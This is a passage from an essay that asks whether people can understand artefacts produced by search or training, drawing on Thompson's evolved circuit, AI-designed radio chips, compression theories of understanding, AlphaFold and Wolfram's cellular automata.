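Thompson started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in a shuffled order, and scored the circuit by how far its average output differed between the two tones. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents picked at random, favouring higher scores. It sometimes spliced two parents together, and it flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. The process ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on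 another project.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output, and after about 4,100 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson needed insight to design the test, even though the circuit itself was designed without any. In earlier experiments he had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold that separates a digital 1 from a 0, and these failed because slight improvements did not change the score.

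Thompson used trial and retention again to find out which cells mattered. A program froze the output of a randomly chosen cell, kept it frozen if the circuit still worked, and released it if not. Only 32 cells were necessary, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them ruined the circuit's performance even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Chip designers work hard to keep such effects from influencing a circuit, but the score did not penalise circuits that relied on them.

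The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked across the temperature range of about 10 °C during the experiment, but its output flickered when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside the chip or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same string into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

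Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried hard to explain the circuit. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram with three parts and found that whenever the input is high, the first two parts settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and the third is static too. A high pulse lasts 500 microseconds for the low tone and 50 for the high one, so the circuit is static for nearly the whole pulse. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output is correct for the pulse's length.

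Some trace of the pulse's length must therefore survive in a circuit where nothing is happening. Thompson and Layzell ruled out hidden activity, very brief stray pulses and the chip's own heating. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips could tell the tones apart, which suggests that the trace depends on some physical property of the original chip. They guessed that a stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

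Thompson and Layzell explained much of the rest. The first part of the circuit starts to oscillate when the pulse ends, and it starts slightly differently after a long pulse than after a short one. The other two parts turn that difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside the path of the signals between the parts, and freezing them probably changes the signals' timing a little. Although this explanation was incomplete, it was enough to answer what an engineer would most want to know, which is whether the circuit might suddenly misbehave after months of good service. Its logic returns to the same fixed state on every pulse, so it is very unlikely to drift slowly into failure.

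Layzell and Jon Bird later evolved circuits that were supposed to oscillate, and one of them worked as a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), even the circuits that worked as intended were often hard to analyse afterwards.

### Radio chips

The small metal structures that carry signals between a radio chip's transistors and its antenna have to let the right frequencies through. Engineers normally design them by adjusting a familiar shape, such as a spiral. At the end of 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Zheng Liu, Aggraj Gupta and colleagues, at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, published a method that represents the structure as a grid of pixels, each on or off, with no starting shape. The largest grids, 25 by 25, have 2^625 possible patterns, or about 10^188.

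*Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes how researchers used simulation software to calculate how example patterns would transmit, reflect and radiate signals, then trained a neural network to predict these properties from the pattern alone. A program generated 4,000 random patterns, used the network to predict how each would behave, selected those closest to the target by a kind of tournament, altered them at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. Designing a structure 300 micrometres across took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by earlier methods.

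Most of the time saved comes from testing candidates with a trained network, whereas Thompson measured every one on real silicon. The network may be wrong about patterns unlike those it learned from, so the group still had to build some of the winners. The handful they built performed about as predicted. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports that an earlier amplifier from Princeton worked from 30 to 94 gigahertz, with an output of roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts and an efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) also combined a neural network with a genetic algorithm in much the same way, and measured a peak efficiency of 51 to 63 per cent at the much lower frequencies of 1.9 to 2.5 gigahertz.

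Uday Khankhoje, a co-author of the 2024 work, said that the devices "ran counter to the usual rules of thumb and human intuition". Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton, in an article quoted by Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, compared one layout to an arbitrary pattern or a QR code. Both remarks suggest that the designs defy intuition, which is a weaker claim than saying they defy explanation, since someone could later work out why an absurd-looking layout works.

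*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a program by Vinay Chenna, an engineer at the University of Southern California. The program starts from a readable shape, flips a random pixel, runs a full simulation, and keeps the change only if the circuit improved. This is the same method as in the paper aeroplane example, but applied to up to seven layers of metal, with about 10^324 possible layouts for a single component. Chenna says he and his colleagues cannot currently explain why the resulting shapes work. His supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, says the same.

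They lack something different from what Thompson and Layzell lacked. The trace in Thompson's circuit comes from an effect that nobody has identified. The physics of the radio chips is familiar, and a simulation based on it predicts their behaviour well enough for Chenna to design with. But the simulation needs the whole pattern as input and doesn't pick out the few features that matter, if only a few do. Somebody could look for them as Thompson did, by changing pixels one at a time in the finished design, but an engineer with a working chip and a deadline has little reason to spend months on that.

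### Training as variation and test

Training a neural network follows the same procedure with a much better way of choosing what to vary. The loss measures success, and the examples provide the test. Suppose a network has a single weight w, multiplies its input by w, and should turn an input of 2 into an output of 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss, taken here as the square of the error, is 16. Calculus shows that raising w slightly would cut the loss at a rate of 16 per unit, so the program might raise w by 0.8, a twentieth of that rate. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. More rounds bring w close to 3.

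The program uses only the slope, never the reason 3 is the right answer, even though that reason is easy to see here. In a network with a billion weights, it calculates a billion slopes at once, which is why training succeeds where Thompson's random flips would be hopeless.

Engineers also run a slower loop around this one. They try different layouts, learning speeds and mixtures of data, compare the trained networks on examples they held back from training, and keep the settings that did best. They often have reasons for what they try, as Watt did, but the reasons are sometimes wrong.

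### Whether theory catches up

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, complained that machine learning had become "alchemy". He was speaking at NIPS, the largest machine learning conference, while accepting an award for a paper he and Ben Recht had published ten years earlier. He granted that alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, dyes and glass, but said they had also believed they could turn lead into gold. He thought alchemy was good enough for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems that would show why the standard techniques work.

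One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. Its inventors said it helps by steadying the inputs to each layer, and people repeated this for years with little evidence. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at MIT added noise that made those inputs less steady, and the networks still trained well. They argued that the technique makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. Rahimi was right to question the original explanation, although nobody had needed a correct one to use the technique.

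Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, replied within a day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before theorists could explain them: lenses and telescopes came before optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before much of aerodynamics. He also warned against working only on methods that already have a tidy theory. He thought this habit had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade, even though they worked.

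LeCun's history is a good reply to anyone who says that people should not build what they can't explain. It is poor evidence that theory always catches up, though people often use it that way, because his list includes only things that people did explain. Suppose that makers had produced a hundred devices before anyone understood them, and that theorists had since explained forty. Those forty would be in the textbooks, each as the opening story of the science it led to, and a speaker who wanted examples would naturally draw on them. His list would look the same if theorists had explained all hundred.

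Things that work without a full explanation are easy to find. Surgeons have used ether since 1846, and scientists still don't agree on how general anaesthetics abolish consciousness. Engineers have had good equations for the motion of a bicycle since 1899, and these predict that a riderless bicycle can stay upright within a certain range of speeds. The popular explanation is that two things keep it upright: the gyroscopic effect of the spinning front wheel, and the fact that this wheel touches the ground behind the steering axis. But in 2011 researchers built a bicycle with neither effect, and it still balanced itself. Engineers therefore have equations that give the right answer, but no short explanation that covers every stable design.

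Such cases don't refute the claim that theory always catches up, either. The claim has no time limit, so a defender can always answer that the theory is on its way, and no observation could count against it. Newcomen's engine, for example, ran for 112 years before Carnot's book. There is also some bias in the other direction, since journalists write about the radio chip that baffles its designers and not about the thousands that don't.

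The theories that succeeded in these cases described what a whole family of machines had in common. Carnot explained a limit that all heat engines share, which depends on two temperatures, and he wrote after a century in which thousands of engines had made efficiency worth a great deal of money. The straight lines in the propeller data likewise hold for a whole family of propellers. Neither theory explains the details of a particular machine, such as why an engine had its valves where it did. Thompson and Layzell, by contrast, were trying to explain a single configuration of a single chip, and after they stopped few people had any reason to continue. Trained networks attract money and attention, as steam engines did, but the history of engines can't settle whether the networks also share a few large-scale quantities, as heat engines share their two temperatures.

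## The argument that understanding is compression

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin thinks that understanding something means having a short description that covers it or, in his words, "comprehension is compression". Carnot's limit, for example, takes one line to write and holds for every heat engine. If Chaitin is right, nobody can understand an artefact that has no compressed theory, and anyone who finds a short enough description of an artefact has understood it. The claim that understanding requires compression has held up fairly well, but the claim that compression is enough has not.

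### From ink spots to programs

Chaitin (2016), in *Doing Mathematics Differently*, traces the idea to Gottfried Leibniz's *Discourse on Metaphysics* of 1686. Leibniz imagined someone splattering ink on a sheet of paper and asked what it would mean for the spots to follow a law. Some equation always passes through all the spots, so having one isn't enough to make a law. If there are 1,000 spots, each at a different distance from the left edge, a polynomial with 1,000 coefficients will go through every one. But listing the heights of the spots also takes only 1,000 numbers, so the polynomial saves nothing. If the spots lie on a straight line, two numbers are enough to give every height. Leibniz concluded that a law has to be simple, and that whatever obeys an extremely complex rule passes for irregular.

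Hermann Weyl, a mathematician who also worked on physics, revived this argument in 1932 but saw that the length of an equation depends on the notation. A curve with a short equation in one set of functions may need a long one in another. Karl Popper devoted a chapter to simplicity two years later but didn't find a mathematical definition of it either.

Chaitin and Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, independently filled the gap in the 1960s by replacing equations with computer programs. *An Algorithmic God* (Chaitin, 2015) describes their shared model, in which a scientific theory is a program that calculates the experimental data. The program and the data are both strings of bits, and the theory is useful to the extent that it has fewer bits than the data. Chaitin compares a theory as long as its data to paying off a ten-dollar debt by borrowing ten dollars. The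 best theory is the shortest, and its length is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the programming language only up to a constant.

Solomonoff wanted to use the model for prediction. His method takes every program that reproduces the data so far, gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), and scores each possible continuation by the total weight of the programs that produce it. A 200-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 210-bit one. Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop. Chaitin was more interested in the limits of mathematics, and showed that people can almost never prove that a theory is the shortest one.

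The model ignores how long a program takes to run, which matters to anyone who wants to use a theory. Chaitin (2002) admits this in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, and says the time may be "totally astronomical". Exhaustive search would count as an excellent theory of chess under this model, because the program is short, however long it takes to run. Chaitin also wonders whether the emphasis on simplicity reveals more about human minds than about the universe.

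### Two-part codes

Chaitin insists that the program must reproduce the data exactly: "No approximations!" Real measurements contain errors, however, and a program that reproduces every error will be mostly a list of errors. A two-part code keeps the list separate from the theory. It describes the data D with a model M, followed by whatever corrections the model needs, so that the total length is

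L(M) + L(D|M)

where L(M) is the length of the model in bits and L(D|M) is the length of the corrections. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that makes this total smallest.

Suppose a camera records the position of a pendulum 1,000 times. Each reading is one of 1,024 possible positions and takes 10 bits, so a plain list takes 10,000 bits. Suppose also that a law of the pendulum's swing takes 200 bits to state and predicts each reading so closely that one of four possible corrections, which takes 2 bits to specify, always makes the prediction exact. The law and its corrections then take 200 + 1,000 × 2 = 2,200 bits, less than a quarter of the length of the list.

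A more detailed law might allow for air resistance and for distortion in the camera's lens. If it takes 1,500 bits to state and cuts the corrections to 1 bit each, the best description depends on how many readings there are:

| Description | 20 readings | 1,000 readings | 10,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 200 bits | 10,000 bits | 100,000 bits |
| Simple law with 2-bit corrections | 240 bits | 2,200 bits | 20,200 bits |
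| Detailed law with 1-bit corrections | 1,520 bits | 2,500 bits | 11,500 bits |

With 20 readings, stating any law takes more bits than it saves. With 1,000, the simple law gives the shortest description, and with 10,000, the detailed one does. A polynomial that passes through all 1,000 readings would need no corrections, but its 1,000 coefficients would take about as many bits as the list. It would also fit the measurement errors as closely as it fits the swing, which statisticians call overfitting, so it would probably predict the next reading badly.

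The corrections are short when the model predicts well. In an ideal code, an outcome that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 4 takes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. This is why research on prediction and research on compression often overlap.

The model for the coin that lands heads nine times in ten is a few words long, and nearly all the rest of the description is corrections. So the coin can have a good theory even though its flips compress badly.

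### Compression as a state of mind

A program on a disk doesn't understand anything, so philosophers who like Chaitin's slogan have to say whose compression counts as understanding. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* starts with his own logic students. Just after cramming for an exam, they may be able to recite more facts about logic than he can, including proofs of 20 or 30 steps. He hasn't memorised those proofs, because he can rebuild them from a few facts and rules. Wilkenfeld holds that this ability is understanding itself, not merely a result of it. On his definition, one person understands a thing better than another does in a given context to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation.

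He knew a graduate student who had memorised an entire proof that a logical system is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step, he could not have reconstructed it, whereas a logician could have worked it out.

Wilkenfeld's definition compares how well people understand something, which helps with simple cases. When he comes home late and tells his six-year-old daughter that a meeting ran long, she understands why he is late, although she has hardly anything to compress. He answers this objection by saying that his spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can work out much more from the same sentence and so understands his lateness better.

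Overfitting causes Wilkenfeld more trouble. He considers 22 data points that roughly follow a simple curve. A much more complicated curve fits them more closely, and can take fewer bits to describe than the simple curve plus a list of its exact errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points. But hardly anyone cares only about those points, so it might be better to conclude that understanding depends on data that people haven't seen yet.

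Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, take this route. In their view, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. The model lets a person predict, and she doesn't need to store separately what she can predict. Compression is therefore a consequence of understanding, or its "representational shadow". They propose that people form models that make the following quantity as small as possible:

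L(D_future|M) + λL(M)

D_future stands for data that have yet to arrive, and λ for the weight someone gives to keeping the model short. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ high, while an ethnographer who cares about the details of one culture may set it low. People have only past data to work with, so they have to hope that a short model will fit future data too.

Queloz and Beckmann also have a theory of why people value understanding. People need to know whom to trust and learn from, but passengers can't watch a pilot land in every kind of weather before they board. A few questions about unfamiliar situations can reveal more than a long record of routine flights. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that the concept of understanding developed as an easy way to find people who will stay competent in new conditions. A model that serves this purpose has to predict well and fit in memory,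 but its owner must also be able to show it to others and teach it. They think the need to show and teach is what pushes people towards a few elegant principles.

This story is plausible, though claims about why a concept developed are hard to test. It helps explain why trained networks are so hard to read. Training rewards a network for predicting well, not for learning things in a form that is easy to teach. Queloz and Beckmann therefore expect what they call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They put many deep learning systems and large climate models in this category. But these models may still have a short theory. In the case of a network, people may have to extract the theory themselves if training didn't reward making it visible.

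*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a definition of understanding meant to cover both machines and people. A system understands some property of its target if it contains a model that tracks real regularities in the target, has a stable connection to the target, and can derive predictions without relying on memorised examples. On this account compression is "necessary but not sufficient", because a system can compress its data by using the wrong regularity. If every photograph of a cow in a training set shows a field, "green background means cow" is a short rule that fits the training set but fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. Freeborn's test is to change things that shouldn't matter, such as the background or the lighting, and see whether the predictions hold.

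Freeborn thinks that trained networks often understand things in this sense, but that their understanding is "fractured". The networks rely on many pieces that each work in a limited range, rather than on a few principles that work everywhere.

This is a claim about whether a network understands its subject, but it is easily mistaken for one about whether people understand the network. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network must have grasped the plot of a detective story to predict the culprit's name at the end. Even if he is right and the network's weights contain a compressed account of the plot, its engineers still need a compressed account of the network to understand it.

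### Compression without understanding

The obvious objection to Chaitin's slogan is that a program that zips a novel hasn't understood it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the zip file doesn't obviously help a reader understand the novel either. They conclude that explanations are the compressions that help people understand. That seems right about explanations, but using it to define understanding would be circular.

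Wilkenfeld answers that only the kind of compression that people can use counts as understanding. A computer might store a proof by noting which symbols tend to repeat, but no person would remember one that way.

An example from Queloz and Beckmann makes this answer look too weak. In the late sixteenth century Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for about two decades, and Johannes Kepler later reduced the records to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, which is a compression that people use. Someone who memorised the shorthand could produce every position in the catalogue from a shorter representation than someone who memorised the original. Wilkenfeld's definition seems to imply that the first person would understand the planets slightly better, though she has only learned a way of writing.

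Their own reply is that every compression exploits some structure, and the important question is where that structure lies. Kepler used regularities in the motion of the planets, so his laws can predict where Venus will be next month. The stenographer used regularities in the notation, which help with other texts in the same notation but not with predicting the motion of planets. A zip program is like the stenographer. Delétang and colleagues used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data from the patterns it had found, and the results were noisy because the patterns were shallow.

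Engineers can often shrink a trained network a great deal by removing weights that make little difference or by storing the rest less precisely. This works because the weights contain redundancy, which may have little to do with how the network tells a cat from a dog. So it is not surprising that Lillicrap and Kording found the shrunken image-recognition networks as hard to understand as the large ones.

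### The Sheffer stroke

In 1993 Paul Humphreys raised a different problem, using an example from logic in which compression captures something real but makes the subject harder to follow. Logicians normally use several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one connective, now called the Sheffer stroke, can replace them all. "A ↑ B" is true unless A and B are both true. "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Four years later Jean Nicod reduced the axioms of propositional logic to one formula written with the stroke. Almost anyone who tries to reason with Nicod's axiom finds it far more confusing than the usual system, so a shorter theory doesn't always bring more understanding.

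Wilkenfeld says that most people learn the stroke system by brute memorisation, so they haven't really compressed anything. Queloz and Beckmann use the two-part code instead. The stroke shortens the vocabulary, which reduces L(M), but it lengthens ordinary statements, which increases L(D|M). Their version of "A if and only if B" has twelve letters and eleven strokes. The shorter formula (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)) means the same thing, but even this is much harder to read than A ↔ B.

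The reply is only partly convincing, because a good code can contain abbreviations. Someone could define "or", "if" and the rest in terms of the stroke once, using a few dozen symbols, and then write every later statement as briefly as before. The total would be only slightly longer than in the usual system, so length can't account for most of the difficulty, which comes from translating strokes into something a person can follow. Description length leaves out this work, just as Chaitin's model leaves out running time. A useful theory has to be short, but people also have to be able to get answers from it without too much effort.

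It also depends on what they want to know. Queloz and Beckmann point out that the stroke is a real discovery for someone who studies logic itself, because it shows how the connectives are related.

### Skill and memory

The philosopher of science Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it that they can use. Equations that nobody can follow would not amount to understanding. A good sign that scientists can use a theory is that they can see roughly what it implies without doing an exact calculation. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

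Wilkenfeld thinks that this fits his definition, which requires both a short representation and a mental process for unpacking it. But he doesn't make clear whether the length of the process counts. If it doesn't, people can make a theory as short as they like by moving its content into the user's skill. "Do what an experienced engineer would do" is a very short theory of bridge building. Similarly, the textbook account of the 6502 processor is short partly because its readers already know what an adder is. If the process does count, an expert's understanding may be quite long, because it includes years of training. Chaitin's model avoids the problem by putting everything into the program.

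Some skilled people can't state what they know. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a chess grandmaster or a wise judge still has a compressed model, since neither could store every earlier case and both can handle new ones. The inference is reasonable, but it provides no way to measure the model's length and offers little help to anyone hoping to get a written theory out of an expert or a network.

Another objection is that people with perfect memories would have no need to compress, so it might seem that they could never understand anything. Wilkenfeld answers that someone can memorize facts and also have a compressed way to rebuild them. He knows his multiplication tables by heart, for example, but can also work them out by repeated addition. He applies similar reasoning to people who rely on computers. A scientist whose computer has just frozen still understands her subject if she knows what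 sort of result to expect, but a person who knows only which button to press understands very little.

Wilkenfeld also argues from the limits of memory that understanding must simplify. If the world is complicated and a person's understanding of it fits in her head, that understanding must be simpler than the world. The argument is sound, but it depends on how much a mind can hold. It gives no reason to think that a complicated thing has a theory short enough to fit, and a mind with more memory could use a longer one.

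For large artefacts the difference could be enormous. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes 16 trillion bits to write down. A theory a thousandth as long would still fill more than 3,000 long books as plain text. Such a theory could exist, and somebody could even find it, without anyone being able to hold it in mind.

### Protein folding as a test

In a 2023 paper, David Krakauer, a complexity scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes complexity science as a coarse-grained approach to complicated systems that aims at understanding, and machine learning as a fine-grained approach that aims at prediction. He has also argued that in complicated subjects, the models that predict best are often the ones people understand least.

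Some laws both predict and explain, such as the law of the pendulum and Kepler's laws. If there is a trade-off between prediction and explanation, it should appear in a subject where a great many details matter at once. Protein folding is a natural test case because it was Marr's main candidate for a problem with no clean theory, and a trained network now predicts the folded shapes.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids and the sequences of related proteins in other organisms. The related sequences help because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution. In a blind test in 2020, the model's typical error in the position of the protein's backbone was about a ten-billionth of a metre, less than the width of a carbon atom.

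AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein chain reaches its final shape. Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane (2022) compared the intermediate steps of AlphaFold 2 and seven other prediction programs with laboratory data on how real proteins fold. The steps gave some information about the real pathways, but less than a trivial method that used features such as chain length. They didn't correlate with folding speed. Nobody trained AlphaFold to imitate folding, so this isn't a failure at the task it was built for.

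AlphaFold can also fail to capture why a protein folds at all. A theory of folding should cover the cases in which folding fails, but when Buel and Walters (2022) gave AlphaFold proteins with single mutations known to disrupt their structure, it predicted much the same folded shapes as for the unmutated proteins.

The network may contain more physics than this suggests. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov (2022) gave AlphaFold candidate shapes for a protein without the related sequences, and found that its confidence scores ranked them very well by accuracy. They argue that it has learned an approximate rule for a shape's energy, and uses the related sequences mainly to find the right region to search. If so, its roughly 93 million parameters may contain a physical theory that nobody has yet written down.

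We can roughly estimate how much AlphaFold compresses protein shapes by treating it as a two-part code. At 32 bits each, its parameters take about 3 billion bits. If a typical protein shape takes 10,000 bits to describe, the roughly 170,000 structures available for training would take 1.7 billion bits, which is less than the network takes. But AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predicted shapes, which would take 2 trillion bits. If most of these predictions are about right, the network is less than a five-hundredth as long as the shapes it supplies, though this doesn't count the corrections or the protein sequences it takes as input. AlphaFold therefore compresses protein shapes a great deal, but it is still as long as hundreds of books and consists of numbers that nobody can understand by reading them.

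The laws of physics are a far shorter theory of the same shapes, but calculating with them is too slow for most proteins. Other short theories of folding are easy to use but predict other things. In 1998 Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker found that the folding speed of small proteins depends strongly on one number, the average distance along the chain between amino acids that touch in the folded shape. Proteins whose contacts are mostly between near neighbours fold faster. This is a good coarse-grained theory in Krakauer's sense, because it leaves out nearly all the chemistry and still predicts folding speed, which AlphaFold does not.

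A biologist needs to know a protein's folded shape to use their rule, and AlphaFold can supply it. So the evidence from proteins supports only part of Krakauer's claim. The best predictor of the shapes is a model that people can't read, but biologists didn't have to give up any understanding to get it, and it lets them apply their coarse-grained theory to many more proteins.

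## Short recipes with unforeseeable results

The recipe for a trained network can be short but too slow to use, like the laws of physics as a theory of protein shapes. The recipe is the code, the data and the random seed, a number that determines every random choice the program makes. Anyone with all three can reproduce the network's weights exactly, so the recipe counts as a description of the weights. It can be far shorter than the weights and still explain nothing about how the network works.

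### The recipe as a description

Suppose that training is deterministic, so that the same code, data and seed always give the same weights. One program that prints the weights is then the training code with the data and seed attached. K(weights), the length of the shortest program that prints them, cannot be greater than the length of this one:

K(weights) ≤ code + data + seed + constant

The constant covers the instructions for combining the pieces and doesn't depend on the network. Real training is often not quite deterministic. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and parallel processors may finish in any order. A full recipe must fix or record that order.

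The inequality applies to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Because the program generated its own training data, its recipe is just the rules of chess, the training code and a seed. If these take 100 kilobytes and the weights take 100 megabytes, the recipe is a thousandth as long as the weights, so at least 99.9 per cent of the weight file is redundant by Kolmogorov's measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, think it would clearly be wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned next to nothing, although the standard theories of information seem to imply it.

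The result is different for a large language model. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes about 140 gigabytes. Suppose it trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 130,000, so that each token takes 17 bits. The text then takes about 32 terabytes, nearly 230 times as much as the weights. The inequality still holds, but it's useless because listing the weights gives a shorter description.

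Compressing the text first would not change this. Finzi and colleagues use a published estimate that about 2.4 bits of each token would remain unpredictable to a language model of any size. At that rate, the compressed text would still take up 4.6 terabytes, more than 30 times the size of the weights.

The weights may still have a description much shorter than 140 gigabytes, because a network doesn't depend on every detail of the text it learned from. Finzi and colleagues use this in a method called requential coding. A teacher network, trained on real text, writes new text for a student network to learn from. The sender and the receiver each keep a copy of the student. When teacher and student give the same probabilities for the next token, the receiver can draw the token from the student with almost no extra information, and the sender has to send more only when the probabilities differ.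 If the teacher gives a token a probability of 1 and the student gives it 1 in 8, the sender sends about 3 bits, plus a small overhead. Together, these bits exactly describe the student's weights, though not the teacher's.

None of these descriptions helps much in understanding the network. Suppose a researcher has AlphaZero's recipe and wants to know why the network prefers one opening to another. She has to run the training, which takes thousands of hours on Google's chips, and the result is only the weights, which she could have requested at the start. To find out whether another seed would have produced the same preference, she has to train again. The recipe is a complete and readable theory of the process that made the network, but a theory of the network's behaviour or mechanism should answer at least some questions with less work than training it.

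### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure of running time called logical depth. The logical depth of a string is the time taken by the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs within a fixed number of bits of the shortest. If only the shortest program counted, a string could be called deep because that program was slow, even if a program one bit longer was quick.

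A string is deep if every short program that produces it takes a long time to run. A record of coin flips is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it. A million zeros are also shallow, because a short program can print them quickly.

AlphaZero's weights look deep. The recipe that produces them takes thousands of hours to run. A program that contains the weights and prints them takes about a second, but it is 1,000 times longer than the recipe, far beyond any sensible allowance for extra length. Nobody has shown that the weights are deep, because some other short program might produce them quickly. If they are deep, the weight file is like a printed table of logarithms, which anybody could recompute from a short rule but which people printed to save themselves the work.

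### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

Much smaller programs also produce results that seem to need all of their running time. The best-known examples come from Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of a software company. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the new middle value for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading the eight new values as a binary number. Rule 30 is 00011110:

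| Three cells | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New middle value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Start with a single 1 in a row of 0s. The pattern centred on it is 010, so it stays 1. The pattern centred on the cell to its left is 001 and the one to its right is 100, so both of those cells become 1. Carrying on in the same way gives:

| Step | Row |
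|---|---|
| 0 | 00000100000 |
| 1 | 00001110000 |
| 2 | 00011001000 |
| 3 | 00110111100 |
| 4 | 01100100010 |
| 5 | 11011110111 |

The column under the starting cell begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and continues without any obvious pattern. There is no known way to find its millionth value much faster than by computing the rows above it, about a trillion cells in all.

Under Rule 128, by contrast, a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step, so a solid block of 1s loses a cell at each end at every step. We can therefore calculate, without running the rule, that a block of 1,000,001 cells will be 400,001 cells wide after 300,000 steps.

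A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome much faster than by running it, so predicting it can require explicit simulation, as Wolfram writes in *A New Kind of Science*. He sorted rules into four classes by how they look when run: some settle down, some repeat, some seem random, and some produce structures that move and collide. From computer experiments, he conjectured that most rules in the last two classes are irreducible.

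Very little of this has been proved. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, point out that even the definition is loose, since it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different machines. The main proved result is Matthew Cook's, that Rule 110 is universal, which means it can run any computer program encoded in its starting row. No procedure can therefore tell, for every starting row, whether the pattern will settle down. Such a procedure could also tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

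This result shows only that some starting rows are hard, not that a particular one is. It also concerns the pattern's whole future, whereas a question about the millionth row has a time limit. No one has even proved that Rule 30 is universal.

An irreducible system can still have a compressed theory. Rule 30 fits in eight bits, and a child can learn to apply it. People therefore have a complete and easily grasped theory of the mechanism, but it doesn't let them predict its behaviour far ahead. Such a rule is also hard to recover from the behaviour it produces, as Wolfram notes and as Braitenberg's law would suggest.

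### Wolfram on machine learning

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (August 2024), Wolfram applied these ideas to trained networks. He replaced the network with a grid of cells in which each row is a time step. A switch at each position decides whether the cell there follows Rule 4 or Rule 146. His program repeatedly flipped one switch at random and kept the change unless it made the result worse. The aim was a pattern that starts from a single black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps.

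The search succeeded easily, and each run produced a different solution. A few were simple, but most were complicated patterns that lasted 50 steps for no reason Wolfram could identify. He could build a simple solution by hand by putting Rule 146 at a single well-chosen position, but the search didn't normally find it. He got similar results when he used 50,000 mutations to train a grid to compute a simple numerical function.

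Wolfram concludes that machine learning searches an enormous supply of complicated computations for one that "just happens to achieve the right results", rather than building a mechanism. He compares this to building a wall from stones that happen to be lying around instead of from bricks made to fit. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available. He also thinks that forcing a system to be understandable would keep it from using irreducible computations, and so take away much of its power.

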